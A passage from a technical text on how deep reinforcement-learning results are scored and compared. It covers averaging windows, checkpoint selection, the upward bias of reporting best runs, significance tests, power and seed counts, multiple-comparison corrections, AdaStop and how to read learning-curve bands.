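Once the rules match, a researcher still has to decide which part of the run to score. Three invented runs show how much this can matter. The researcher divides training into ten equal parts and records the average return in each:

| Run | Returns in the ten parts | Average | Last part | Best part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 400, 700, then 800 in each of the other eight | 750 | 800 | 800 |
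| Slow | 0, 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 700, 900, 1,000, 1,000 | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unstable | 300, 600, 900, 1,200, 900, 700, 800, 600, 500, 400 | 690 | 400 | 1,200 |

Each run scores better on one measure. Averaging over the whole of training favors fast learning and counts every bad episode, which suits an agent whose reward during learning matters. But a run can keep a high average after its performance has collapsed, as the unstable run does here. Machado and colleagues show a real case in the game Centipede, where the method with hand-designed features reached a high score early and then lost most of it, but still had a much better average than DQN.

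The PPO paper takes this average over episodes, while the area under a learning curve averages over time. Suppose an agent's episodes last 500 steps and score 100 points during the first million steps, then last 2,000 steps and score 500 points during the second million. The agent plays 2,000 short episodes and 500 long ones. The average over episodes is 180, because the short episodes outnumber the long ones, but the average over time is 300.

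An average over the end of training, usually the last 100 episodes, reflects the level an agent finally reaches, so a late collapse lowers it. The share of training it covers depends on the task. A million steps of HalfCheetah contain exactly 1,000 episodes, so the last 100 are the final tenth. If every episode of an Atari game lasts the full 30 minutes, each takes 27,000 timesteps and the last 100 take 2.7 million, more than a quarter of PPO's training. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting this average at several points in training (10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames) to show both learning speed and final level.

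The agent is still learning and exploring during those last 100 episodes, so the score comes from a series of slightly different policies. To measure a single policy, the researcher has to freeze the weights and run separate evaluation episodes, often with less random exploration. Henderson and colleagues call the first approach the online view and the second the policy optimisation view. They had to modify one widely used DDPG implementation because it evaluated only part of an episode at a time and trained in between, so a single return could come from several policies. Their version ran ten complete episodes with one fixed policy.

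The gap between training and evaluation scores depends on how much the agent explores. Castro and colleagues found almost no difference for their agents, which took random actions 1% of the time in training and 0.1% in evaluation. The original DQN took random actions 10% of the time in training, so its two scores would be less likely to match as closely.

Separate evaluation leaves open which policy to test. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and the obvious choice is the final one. It costs nothing to select, but training does not improve steadily, and the final update may be a bad one. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens to PPO, with 30 seeds on each of seven tasks, five of them from MuJoCo. They estimated the true return of every policy along the way from 500 episodes, then calculated how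 much of its peak the latest policy had lost:

degradation = (best − latest) / (best − the lower of latest and average so far)

The median degradation was 12% on Swimmer, 23% on Hopper, 32% on HalfCheetah and 44% on Walker2d. If the best policy so far scored 3,000 and the average was 2,000, a degradation of 44% would put the latest policy at 2,560, a drop of 44% of the gap between the best score and the average.

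The researchers then tried choosing a checkpoint with separate evaluation episodes, five per checkpoint, which added an overhead of about 20% of training. Excluding ties, the chosen policy was truly better than the final one in 66% of cases with degradation below a quarter, and in every case with degradation above three quarters. Selection by recent training scores was less reliable: when degradation was low, it beat the final policy only 44% of the time. These results give a good practical reason to keep the best checkpoint, but reporting its score is difficult because the evaluation used to select it is no longer a fair measure of its performance.

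### PPO against ACER on 49 games

The PPO paper gives a real example of two measures disagreeing. Schulman and colleagues trained A2C, ACER and PPO three times on each of 49 Atari games, averaged the three runs, and gave each game to the algorithm with the highest average:

| Averaging window | A2C | ACER | PPO | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of training | 1 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Last 100 episodes | 1 | 28 | 19 | 1 |

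Both rows come from the same runs, so different seeds can't explain the reversal. PPO lost the lead on at least 11 games when the window moved to the end of training. The likely reason is that PPO learned faster on those games but ACER had overtaken it by 10 million timesteps. Stopping at a different point could have changed the second row.

Which row is more relevant depends on the goal. The first is useful to someone who can train only briefly or whose agent must perform well while learning. If the goal is the best policy after 10 million steps, the second row is more relevant, and it favours ACER. The paper's introduction describes PPO as much simpler than ACER and similar in performance on Atari, and the performance claim is a fair reading of the two rows together. A reader who saw only the first row would probably conclude that PPO was the better algorithm.

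Counting wins also hides their size. These are some of the averages over the last 100 episodes:

| Game | ACER | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 50.0 | 9,928.7 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 32.5 |
| Time Pilot | 4,175.7 | 4,342.0 |
| Boxing | 98.9 | 94.6 |
| Gopher | 37,802.3 | 2,932.9 |
| Pong | 20.7 | 20.7 |

PPO gets one win for Kangaroo, where ACER barely learned to score, and one for Time Pilot, where PPO leads by 4%. ACER gets one each for Boxing and Gopher. In the printed averages, ACER leads on 27 games and ties with PPO on Pong and on Venture, where all three algorithms scored 0. The paper counts only one tie, so ACER's 28th win must come from a difference too small to appear at one decimal place.

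With three runs per game, the closer wins could easily go the other way in a repeat. If PPO and ACER were equal on every game, so that each win was a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would happen about 11% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 28 to 19 about 24% of the time. The two algorithms do differ on games like Kangaroo and Gopher, but the win counts are weak evidence about which would win more games in a new set of runs.

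### Why the best result is too high

Each of those wins at least used the average of all three runs. A researcher who reports only the best run will overstate the algorithm's typical performance, and the more runs there are to choose from, the larger the error. If returns follow a bell curve, the expected best of n runs, in standard deviations above the true mean, is

n × ∫ x · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

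Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the other runs fall below x. For an algorithm with a true mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 500, this gives:

| Number of runs | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3,423 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3,581 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3,769 |

If a paper reported the best of five runs for a new algorithm and the mean of five for an identical baseline, the new algorithm would look better by 581 points on average. Reporting the best run for both would still favour the more erratic algorithm. A rival with a higher mean of 3,200 but a standard deviation of 200 has an expected best of five of only 3,433, so it would usually rank below the worse algorithm. The bias can be larger when runs either succeed or fail. In the previous section's example, where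 half the runs score 1,000 and half score 0, the best of three is 1,000 seven times out of eight, so its expected value is 875, while the true mean is 500.

Averaging the best few runs reduces this bias but does not remove it. The top two of five runs average 0.83 standard deviations above the true mean, and the top five of ten average 0.74. Henderson and colleagues surveyed how many runs seven papers reported, and found such selection in two. The A3C paper used the top five runs, and the ACKTR paper used the top two or three. The five A3C runs came from 50 with different learning rates, so the selection included some tuning as well as luck. Dropping the worst runs also makes an algorithm look more consistent than it is, because the error bars leave out the failed runs.

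Taking the maximum over checkpoints has a similar effect within a single run. Suppose a policy has stopped improving at a true return of 1,000, and single episodes vary around that with a standard deviation of 300. An evaluation of ten episodes then has a standard error of 95. The best of ten such evaluations will average about 1,146, and the best of 100 about 1,238. Machado and colleagues recommend evaluating the chosen checkpoint a second time, independently, which removes the bias from lucky episodes and gives a fair estimate for that policy. But the score still measures the best point in the run, while other papers' final scores measure the end.

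Published results for TRPO on Hopper are hard to compare because some are average returns and others are maximums. Henderson and colleagues list an average of 1,183 from one paper and maximums of 2,486 and 3,669 from two others. The implementations also differed, so the choice of measure explains only part of the range. When Henderson and colleagues ran one of those implementations themselves, the average was 2,021 and the maximum was 3,229. With another, the two differed by only 69 points, so readers can't use a standard correction to convert one measure to the other.

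### CURL and SUNRISE

The published results for CURL and SUNRISE, two algorithms from 2020 and 2021, show how selection can distort a whole benchmark. Both were tested on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games on which the agent gets only 100,000 timesteps of experience, and compared with DER, a version of Rainbow adapted to learn from little data. All three are value-based on this benchmark, not policy-gradient algorithms, but the scoring problem is the same. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained DER 100 times on each game and scored it by the methods used in the CURL and SUNRISE papers.

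The published CURL results used the highest score from ten evaluations during each training run. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results rose far above those published for CURL. The published figures had put CURL ahead, but when both algorithms were scored at the end of training, the evidence strongly favoured DER.

SUNRISE's score on each game was the best of eight hyperparameter settings, with three runs per setting. To imitate this, the researchers gave DER a dummy hyperparameter that did nothing and picked the best of eight groups of three identically configured runs. This selection could explain much of SUNRISE's advantage over DER. An average of three runs has a standard deviation 0.58 times that of one run, and the best of eight such averages is expected to be 1.42 of these smaller standard deviations above the mean. That adds about 0.82 of a single run's standard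 deviation to the score. Averaging over 26 games tends to cancel ordinary luck, but not this bias, because it raises the expected score on every game.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that training N agents and keeping the best is a different algorithm from training one. This is their reply to the defence that reporting the best run is reasonable because users can also train several agents and keep the best. The best-of-N algorithm needs N times as much training, and the best of N runs is a single result from it. With N = 10, a researcher would need 50 runs to estimate its average performance from five independent results, and a fair comparison would also give the baseline ten runs per result.

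## How many runs a comparison on one task needs

Luck can put either of two equally good algorithms ahead, even when both are tested under the same rules and scored the same way. If a new algorithm averages 4,900 on HalfCheetah over five runs and an older one averages 3,500, the new one may be better, or it may have had luckier runs. A statistical test estimates how often luck alone would produce such a gap, and a power calculation estimates how many runs a researcher needs to detect a real difference.

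### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

The null hypothesis is that the two algorithms have the same true mean return on the task. The p-value is the probability of a gap between the sample means at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis, and call the difference significant, when p is below a threshold α of 0.05. Most use a two-sided test, which counts large gaps in either direction. A one-sided test counts only gaps in a direction the researcher chose in advance.

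The false positive rate is how often a test reports a difference between algorithms that perform the same. If the test's assumptions hold, this rate equals α, or 1 in 20. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size, and 80% is the conventional target. It depends on the number of runs and on the relative effect size:

ε = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the true means, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations across runs. If returns have a standard deviation of 1,000, a 500-point advantage is an effect size of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 100, the effect size is 5. A number of runs that is plenty on one task can therefore be far too few on another.

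A low-powered experiment misses real improvements and also makes the significant results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers make 100 comparisons at a significance threshold of 0.05, half between equal algorithms and half between algorithms that really differ. If their test has 27% power, they will find about 13 of the 50 real differences and report 2.5 false ones, so about one in six of their significant results is wrong. With 86% power, about one in 18 would be wrong. A p-value of 0.05 therefore does not mean that there is a 5% chance that the algorithms are equal.

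### Welch's test on two versions of DDPG

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, work through a comparison of two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah. One explores by adding noise to its actions, the other by adding noise to the weights of its policy network. These are the mean returns, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Runs of each version | Action noise | Weight noise |
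|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,523 (1,341) | 4,905 (990) |
| 10 | 3,690 (1,086) | 5,323 (1,454) |

Welch's t-test suits this comparison because it allows the two algorithms to have different standard deviations. It divides the gap between the means by the standard error of that gap:

t = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

With five runs each, the gap is 1,382 and its standard error is 745, so t = 1.85. The size of t needed for significance depends on the degrees of freedom, which reflect how precisely the data determine the standard deviations:

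ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [ (s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1) ]

This gives ν = 7.4 degrees of freedom, slightly below the maximum of 8 for two groups of five. A two-sided test at the 5% level then requires t to be at least 2.34, compared with 1.96 for very many runs. The result is therefore not significant, with p about 0.1.

That does not show that the two versions are equally good. Colas and colleagues calculated that, if the true standard deviations matched the measured ones, the test would miss a true gap of 1,382 in 51% of comparisons with five runs of each version and 19% with ten. These figures are for a one-sided test, but the p-value of 0.1 is two-sided. The two-sided test would miss the gap about 64% of the time with five runs and 31% with ten, and it would need about 13 runs of each version to bring that below 20%.

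With ten runs each, the difference was significant at the 0.05 level. The paper reports p = 0.0037, but its printed means and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.011.

Significant results from small experiments tend to overestimate the difference between algorithms. If both algorithms have the same measured spread, the gap between their means must be at least 2.27 standard deviations to be significant with three runs each, 1.46 with five and 0.94 with ten. If the true gap is 1 standard deviation, an experiment with five runs each can reach significance only by overestimating the gap or underestimating the spread. If researchers mostly publish significant results, published improvements will look larger than they are.

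### Power with three, five, ten and twenty runs

In a follow-up, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six tests:

- the ordinary t-test, which assumes equal standard deviations
- Welch's t-test
- the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores
- the ranked t-test, which applies a t-test to the ranks
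- the bootstrap interval for the difference in means
- the permutation test, which shuffles the algorithm labels

They drew samples from three kinds of simulated distribution (bell-shaped, skewed and two-peaked) and from real data, 192 runs each of SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah. To measure false positives, they shifted the two distributions to have the same centre, drew small samples, and counted how often each test reported a difference. To measure power, they moved one distribution away by a known effect size. This is how often Welch's test detected the difference when scores followed a bell curve:

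| Runs per algorithm | Effect size 0.5 | Effect size 1 | Effect size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 11.5% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 26.9% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 18.6% | 55.3% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 34.0% | 86.2% | not tested |

With three runs per algorithm, a researcher would miss a difference of one standard deviation (an effect size of 1) almost nine times out of ten. At an effect size of 0.5, 50 runs gave 69% power and 100 gave 94%. The paper's rule of thumb is about 100 runs for an effect size of 0.5, 20 for 1, and 5 to 10 for 2.

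A standard approximation for 80% power gives similar answers:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / ε² ≈ 15.7 / ε²

The 1.96 is the two-sided 5% threshold on a bell curve, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% of experiments to exceed that threshold. The formula gives 16 runs at effect size 1 and 63 at 0.5. Because ε is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula's results are slightly too low because it treats the standard deviations as known, which matters most when n is small. At effect size 2 it gives four runs, but the table shows that even five are not quite enough.

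In the real data, SAC led TD3 by about 1,300 points, an effect size of 0.93. Both implementations date from 2019, so this is not a current ranking. Colas and colleagues write that comparing means with 80% power takes 10 to 15 runs, but their tables indicate 15 to 20. When they shifted the SAC and TD3 scores to an effect size of 1, slightly larger than the real one, Welch's test had 59% power with ten runs and 88% with 20. The table behind the lower estimate seems to have its column headings in the wrong order, because it lists some power for the Mann-Whitney test with two runs per algorithm, which is impossible.

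### The smallest possible p-value

A permutation test assumes that if two algorithms are equivalent, the labels on their runs are arbitrary. The researcher pools all the scores, divides them into two groups of the original sizes in every possible way, and calculates the p-value as the share of divisions with a gap at least as large as the real one. Three runs per algorithm allow few divisions, which limits how small the p-value can be.

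Three runs against three make six scores, and there are 20 ways to choose which three belong to the first algorithm. The most extreme result is that every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other. Only one of the 20 divisions matches it, plus its mirror image, in which the other algorithm wins every time. The two-sided p-value is then 2/20, so it can never be lower than 0.1, however large the gap is. More runs lower this limit quickly:

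| Runs per algorithm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

The Mann-Whitney test has the same limit because it uses the same divisions, with ranks instead of scores. In the 2019 simulations, it had zero power with three runs, even at effect size 2. The permutation test in that study detected an effect size of 1 in 25% of three-run experiments, which an exact version could not do. The program apparently rejected the null hypothesis whenever the two groups did not overlap. Two identical algorithms produce non-overlapping groups of three 10% of the time, twice the intended error rate. Colas and colleagues advise against the permutation test with fewer than ten runs, but an exact version with three runs would have too little power rather than too many false positives.

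Welch's test has no such minimum, because it assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, three scores that lie close together are evidence that the algorithm varies little. The bell-curve assumption can fail badly when runs either succeed or fail. In the earlier example, where half of an algorithm's runs score 1,000 and half score 0, about 1 in 32 comparisons between two identical copies will have three successes for one copy and three failures for the other. Both sample standard deviations are then zero, so t is infinite and Welch's p-value is 0. A permutation test on the same six runs would give 0.1.

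### Tests that find too many differences

To compare two algorithms on one task with the bootstrap, a researcher repeatedly resamples each algorithm's runs, computes the gap between the two means each time, and declares a difference if the middle 95% of those gaps excludes zero. This treats a handful of runs as if they were the whole distribution, so it still makes an assumption about the shape of the scores.

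With few runs, the bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. The variance of the resampled means is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n on average, where n is the number of runs per algorithm. The bootstrap also doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from a few runs, whereas Welch's test does so by raising its threshold. For bell-shaped scores, the bootstrap behaves roughly like a t-test with a threshold of 1.96 × √((n − 1)/n). With five runs per algorithm, this threshold is 1.75, but it should be about 2.31. The resulting false positive rate is about 18% with three runs per algorithm, 12% with five, 8% with ten and 6% with 20.

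Results from real runs are similar. In the 2018 study, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one DDPG version and repeatedly split some of them into two groups, so any significant difference between the groups was a false positive. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. In the comparison of the two DDPG versions, the five-run bootstrap interval ran from 795 to 2,692, excluding zero, while Welch's test on the same runs found no significant difference. Colas and colleagues first advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, and in 2019 they raised this to 50. Their advice applies to comparisons on a single task; the stratified bootstrap used for whole suites has more runs to draw on.

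Statistics textbooks often recommend rank tests for scores that don't follow a bell curve, but one such test, the Mann-Whitney, gave many false positives when one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, and the rate rose with more runs. The test is sensitive to whether a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of the other more than half the time. This can happen even when the two distributions have the same median, if their shapes differ, and more runs make it easier to detect. A positive result could reasonably support the claim that one algorithm usually wins, but it isn't reliable evidence of a difference in means or medians.

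Welch's test was the most robust of the six. Still, its false positive rate was around 10% in some comparisons with a skewed distribution, even with many runs. The rate was also slightly too high with fewer than ten runs when one distribution had two peaks. Colas and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter threshold, such as α = 0.01, when the shape of the distributions is uncertain. For 80% power, this raises the approximate number of runs needed by about 50%, from 15.7/ε² to 23.4/ε².

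### Planning from a pilot experiment

The formulas require a standard deviation, which researchers usually estimate from a small pilot experiment. The guide *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends about ten seeds for this pilot. The researcher then picks the smallest improvement worth detecting and calculates how many seeds the full experiment needs. The guide's minimal version of this procedure assumes paired results, where variation shared by two runs with the same seed cancels out. Deep reinforcement-learning runs that share a seed are barely correlated, so the unpaired formula above is safer.

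A small pilot can badly misestimate the standard deviation. For normally distributed scores, the standard deviation of five runs is 6% too low on average, but Colas and colleagues point out that an error of 40% is also possible. In their example, the true effect size is 0.9 and a one-sided test needs 17 runs per algorithm for 80% power. If the pilot underestimates both standard deviations by 40%, the calculation gives only seven runs, and the real power is just under 50%. With a five-run pilot for each algorithm, the pooled standard deviation is at least 40% too low about 6% of the time. Colas and colleagues recommend pilots of at least 20 runs, and then more runs than the calculation gives. A 20-run pilot is larger than most published experiments, so its runs can also serve as a large part of the experiment itself.

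Using the pilot's gap as the target is also risky, because researchers are more likely to continue after a promising pilot, and the gap in a promising pilot is probably larger than the true gap. If the true gap between the two DDPG versions were half the observed 1,382, a two-sided test would need about 47 runs of each instead of 13. Choosing the smallest useful improvement as the target in advance avoids this problem, because the target then doesn't depend on the pilot's result.

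Henderson and colleagues used a fixed target of this kind, a 25% improvement. They multiplied each algorithm's five scores by 1.25, simulated many experiments by resampling, and counted how often the improvement was significant. Five runs were enough for TRPO on Hopper, but not for the more variable algorithms and tasks. The paper's confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 140 points for TRPO on Hopper, so a 25% improvement, about 740 points, is an effect size above 5. For PPO on HalfCheetah, the standard deviation is about 1,430 points, and detecting a similar improvement of 760 points would take nearly 60 runs per algorithm.

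### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing several algorithms on several tasks creates many chances for a false positive. Four algorithms give six pairwise comparisons on one task and 24 on four tasks. If none of the algorithms differed and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, for six comparisons and 71% for 24. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate.

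The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of comparisons, which keeps the family-wise rate below α even when the comparisons are not independent. Henderson and colleagues published t-tests for all six pairs of their four algorithms on HalfCheetah, with five runs each:

| Pair | p-value |
|---|---|
| DDPG and TRPO | 0.002 |
| ACKTR and TRPO | 0.024 |
| DDPG and PPO | 0.029 |
| PPO and TRPO | 0.067 |
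| DDPG and ACKTR | 0.102 |
| PPO and ACKTR | 0.448 |

Three of these are below 0.05, but the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and only DDPG's lead over TRPO passes it. On Hopper, two pairs had p-values of 0.033, which also miss the threshold. The correction lowers power, so DDPG's lead over PPO on HalfCheetah may still be real. Researchers can limit this loss of power by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. Testing only whether a new algorithm beats three baselines takes three comparisons per task instead of six, which raises the threshold to 0.017.

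Testing every checkpoint on a learning curve adds still more comparisons. Dividing α by 100 for 100 checkpoints is stricter than necessary if the researcher wants to show a sustained lead. Colas and colleagues suggest choosing a criterion first, such as a significant difference at more than 50 of the 100 checkpoints. If the algorithms perform equally well, the expected number of false positives is 100α. The probability of 50 or more can't exceed 100α/50, or 2α, because a higher probability would push the expected number above 100α. Testing each checkpoint at α = 0.025 therefore keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%.

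### Adding runs until there is a decision

Fixing the number of runs in advance can waste computation when the difference turns out to be large. A researcher could instead train five agents with each algorithm, run a test, and add more agents if the result is not significant, but each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. With five tests at equal intervals, each at the 5% level, the researcher would find a significant difference between two equal algorithms about 14% of the time.

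*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method from clinical trials that allows for these repeated tests. The researcher chooses a batch size N and a maximum number of batches K, and gives each test an error allowance of α/K. After each batch, AdaStop calculates the gap between the algorithms over all runs so far. It shuffles the labels within each batch to find how often the shuffled data would produce a gap that large without having stopped the experiment earlier. If that share is within the allowance, the experiment ends with a decision. Otherwise, the researcher trains another batch, up to K batches in total.

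With batches of five runs, at most six batches and α = 0.05, the allowance is 0.0083. The smallest possible p-value for five runs against five is 0.0079, so when comparing two algorithms, AdaStop can stop after the first batch only if every run of one beats every run of the other.

The paper compares SAC with three older algorithms, PPO, DDPG and TRPO, using at most 30 runs of each. On HalfCheetah, five runs were enough to show that SAC outperformed PPO. On Hopper, ten runs were enough to show that SAC outperformed DDPG and TRPO, but 30 did not settle whether SAC or PPO was better. The paper describes the SAC and PPO result as equal performance. That is too strong, because even a single Welch's test with 30 runs per algorithm missed a difference of half a standard deviation 52% of the time in the 2019 simulations.

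When there are more than two algorithms, AdaStop controls the family-wise error rate with a step-down procedure. It starts with the pair that has the largest gap and compares that gap with the largest gap among all pairs in each shuffle. If the gap is large enough, AdaStop declares the two algorithms different, removes the pair, and repeats the test on the remaining pairs. It stops at the first pair that fails the test. This procedure usually detects more differences than Bonferroni because it accounts for the overlap between comparisons.

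AdaStop's control of the error rate is exact only when two algorithms have identical score distributions. If they have the same mean but one is more erratic, AdaStop may correctly find that the distributions differ, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that one mean is higher. This mistake becomes less likely with more runs, so Mathieu and colleagues advise setting the maximum to at least 30 runs per algorithm (N × K ≥ 30) and call the winner only "most likely better".

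### Run counts in published papers

Most published papers have used far fewer runs than recommended. In the 2017 survey by Henderson and colleagues, two papers reported only their best runs. Of the rest, three used five runs, one used three, and one used between three and nine. Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend a specific number and suggested power analysis instead. Run counts were similarly low at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, where Mathieu and colleagues found 18 papers with MuJoCo experiments. Eleven used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten.

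The number of seeds in 2026 papers varies widely, from three in *RLDISCOVER* to 100 in Tanaka and Mahmood's study. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a Mann-Whitney test on one noisy task found no significant difference between the new method and its baselines with five seeds, but with 15 seeds the difference was significant against every baseline (p < 0.002). The authors then simulated a case where the baselines' worst results were 1.5 times as bad as the new method's. The test had 33% power with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15. The simulation resampled the original five results, so it has the same weakness as any five-run pilot, and the true power could be lower.

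Faster simulators have made larger experiments affordable. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, introduce a set of robot tasks with safety constraints that runs on a GPU version of MuJoCo. They trained eight algorithms, most of them based on PPO, 20 times on each of eight tasks. Then they measured how far the 95% confidence interval extended either side of the mean:

| Seeds | Average half-width, as a share of the mean |
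|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With ten seeds, the half-width of the interval was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, where agents sometimes failed to learn anything useful. With 20 seeds, it was still about 30% on the hardest tasks. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that adding seeds beyond five helps little on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results. But the confidence intervals can still be too wide at five seeds to distinguish two algorithms. If each algorithm has a half-width of 22% with five seeds, the interval for the difference between them is about ±26%, so an observed improvement of 20% would not be significant. On the hardest tasks, the margin would be nearly 40% even with ten seeds.

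A comparison needs even more runs when each run only counts as a success or a failure. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without memory in a grid world. It calculates that detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of runs that learn the task, with 80% power, would take 93 seeds, and that a 5-point difference would take 369. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds per algorithm. When all 50 runs succeed, its 95% interval for the success rate is 92.9% to 100%. With three successes in three runs, the same formula gives an interval of 44% to 100%.

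## What learning curves from a few runs can show

Papers on policy-gradient algorithms usually show one learning curve per algorithm, averaged over a few runs, with a shaded band around it. Researchers have compared an algorithm with itself in this way and got two separate curves whose bands barely touched, as if the upper curve came from a clearly better algorithm.

### How a curve is built

Some researchers log the return of every training episode, while others pause training at regular intervals to test the current policy. Colas and colleagues (2018) averaged ten evaluation episodes for each point on a run's curve.

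Logged training episodes end at different times in different runs, so researchers can't average their returns directly. They usually use binning, dividing training into equal intervals of, say, 50,000 steps and averaging the returns of the episodes that end in each one. Patterson and colleagues instead assign every step the return of the episode it belongs to, so a single run's curve stays flat during each episode and changes only when the next one begins.

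They also recommend putting steps rather than episodes on the horizontal axis. An agent might spend 9,999 steps exploring a maze in its first episode and then solve it almost perfectly in its second. On a plot against episodes, it would seem to learn much faster than an agent that found the exit after 100 steps and improved gradually, although the two may have needed similar amounts of experience.

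Many researchers smooth each curve with a moving average. This hides some of the noise between evaluations, but it also changes the curve's shape. If the return rises by 1,000 points per million steps, an average over the previous 200,000 steps lags by 100,000 steps and is 100 points too low. If a policy collapses from 3,000 to 0 for one evaluation, a ten-evaluation average dips by only 300 points. Smoothing also doesn't remove luck that lasts for a whole run, so a smooth curve may still come from three runs that happened to go well.

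Finally, the researcher averages the runs at each point and draws a band to show either how much the runs vary or how uncertain their mean is.

### What the shaded band means

Let s be the sample standard deviation of the runs' returns at one point on the curve. The band extends above and below the mean by a multiple of s, which depends on the type of band and the number of runs:

| Runs | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% t interval |
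|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | s | 0.58s | 2.48s |
| 5 | s | 0.45s | 1.24s |
| 10 | s | 0.32s | 0.72s |
| 20 | s | 0.22s | 0.47s |

With three runs, a 95% confidence interval is more than four times as wide as a standard-error band drawn from the same data. Patterson and colleagues advise against standard-error bands because they are confidence intervals with a low, unstated confidence level. With five runs, that level is about 63%.

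Suppose two algorithms finish training with mean scores of 3,500 and 4,500 over five runs each, both with a standard deviation of 800. The standard-error bands, 3,142 to 3,858 and 4,142 to 4,858, do not overlap. The standard-deviation bands, 2,700 to 4,300 and 3,700 to 5,300, do. The 95% intervals, roughly 2,507 to 4,493 and 3,507 to 5,493, overlap so much that the difference looks unconvincing. Welch's test gives p = 0.08 whichever band the researcher draws.

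Readers often judge a difference by whether the bands overlap. For five runs per algorithm and equal standard deviations, this table shows how large the gap between the means must be before the bands separate, and what a two-sided t-test would give at that gap:

| Type of band | Gap needed | p-value at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.89s | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 2s | 0.013 |
| 95% t interval | 2.48s | 0.004 |

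At any given point on the learning curves, the standard-error bands of two identical algorithms will separate about one time in five. Separated 95% intervals are much stronger evidence of a difference, but overlapping ones don't show that the algorithms are equal. With five runs each and a standard deviation of s across runs, a gap of 1.46s between the means is significant at the 5% level, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 2.48s.

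Patterson and colleagues suggest plotting the difference between the two algorithms with a single confidence band, so that readers can see where the band excludes zero. In their example, which compares DQN with another value-based algorithm on a simple car-driving task, the separate curves look almost identical early in training, and the difference curve is clearer. They also pair runs by seed to narrow the band, but this helps little in deep reinforcement learning. Without pairing, the band for five runs per algorithm extends about 1.46s on either side of the difference.

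Other papers shade the area between the best and worst runs, as the original SAC paper did with five runs. When Patterson and colleagues repeated its HalfCheetah experiment with 30 runs, their band was wider, even after they had matched the published mean. They came closest to the published figure by keeping only the best five of the 30 runs, which they call bad practice and did only to try to reproduce the figure. However, this kind of band tends to widen as runs are added. For normally distributed scores, its expected width is 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 4.1 with 30. Any five of the 30 runs would usually have given a narrower band, so the match is not evidence that the SAC paper's runs were selected.

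The range of five runs is also a poor guide to future runs, because it has only an 8% chance of covering at least 90% of the results the algorithm would produce. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals instead, which start from percentiles of the observed runs and widen to allow for the small sample. Without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution, a researcher needs at least 46 runs to be 95% confident that the interval covers 90% of results.

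A narrow band can also mean that none of the few runs happened to fail. Patterson and colleagues describe a task on which about 5% of DQN's runs performed very badly. A ten-run experiment has about a 60% chance of including none of these failures, in which case it overestimates the mean and understates the spread. In their example, several standard kinds of 95% interval missed the true mean. Accurate bootstrap intervals required about 20 runs, and an accurate mean required 30.

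### Ten TRPO runs split in two

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average curve. The two curves separated as if they came from different algorithms. An average t-test "across entire training distribution" gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, and the researchers concluded that changing the seeds was enough to "create statistically different distributions".

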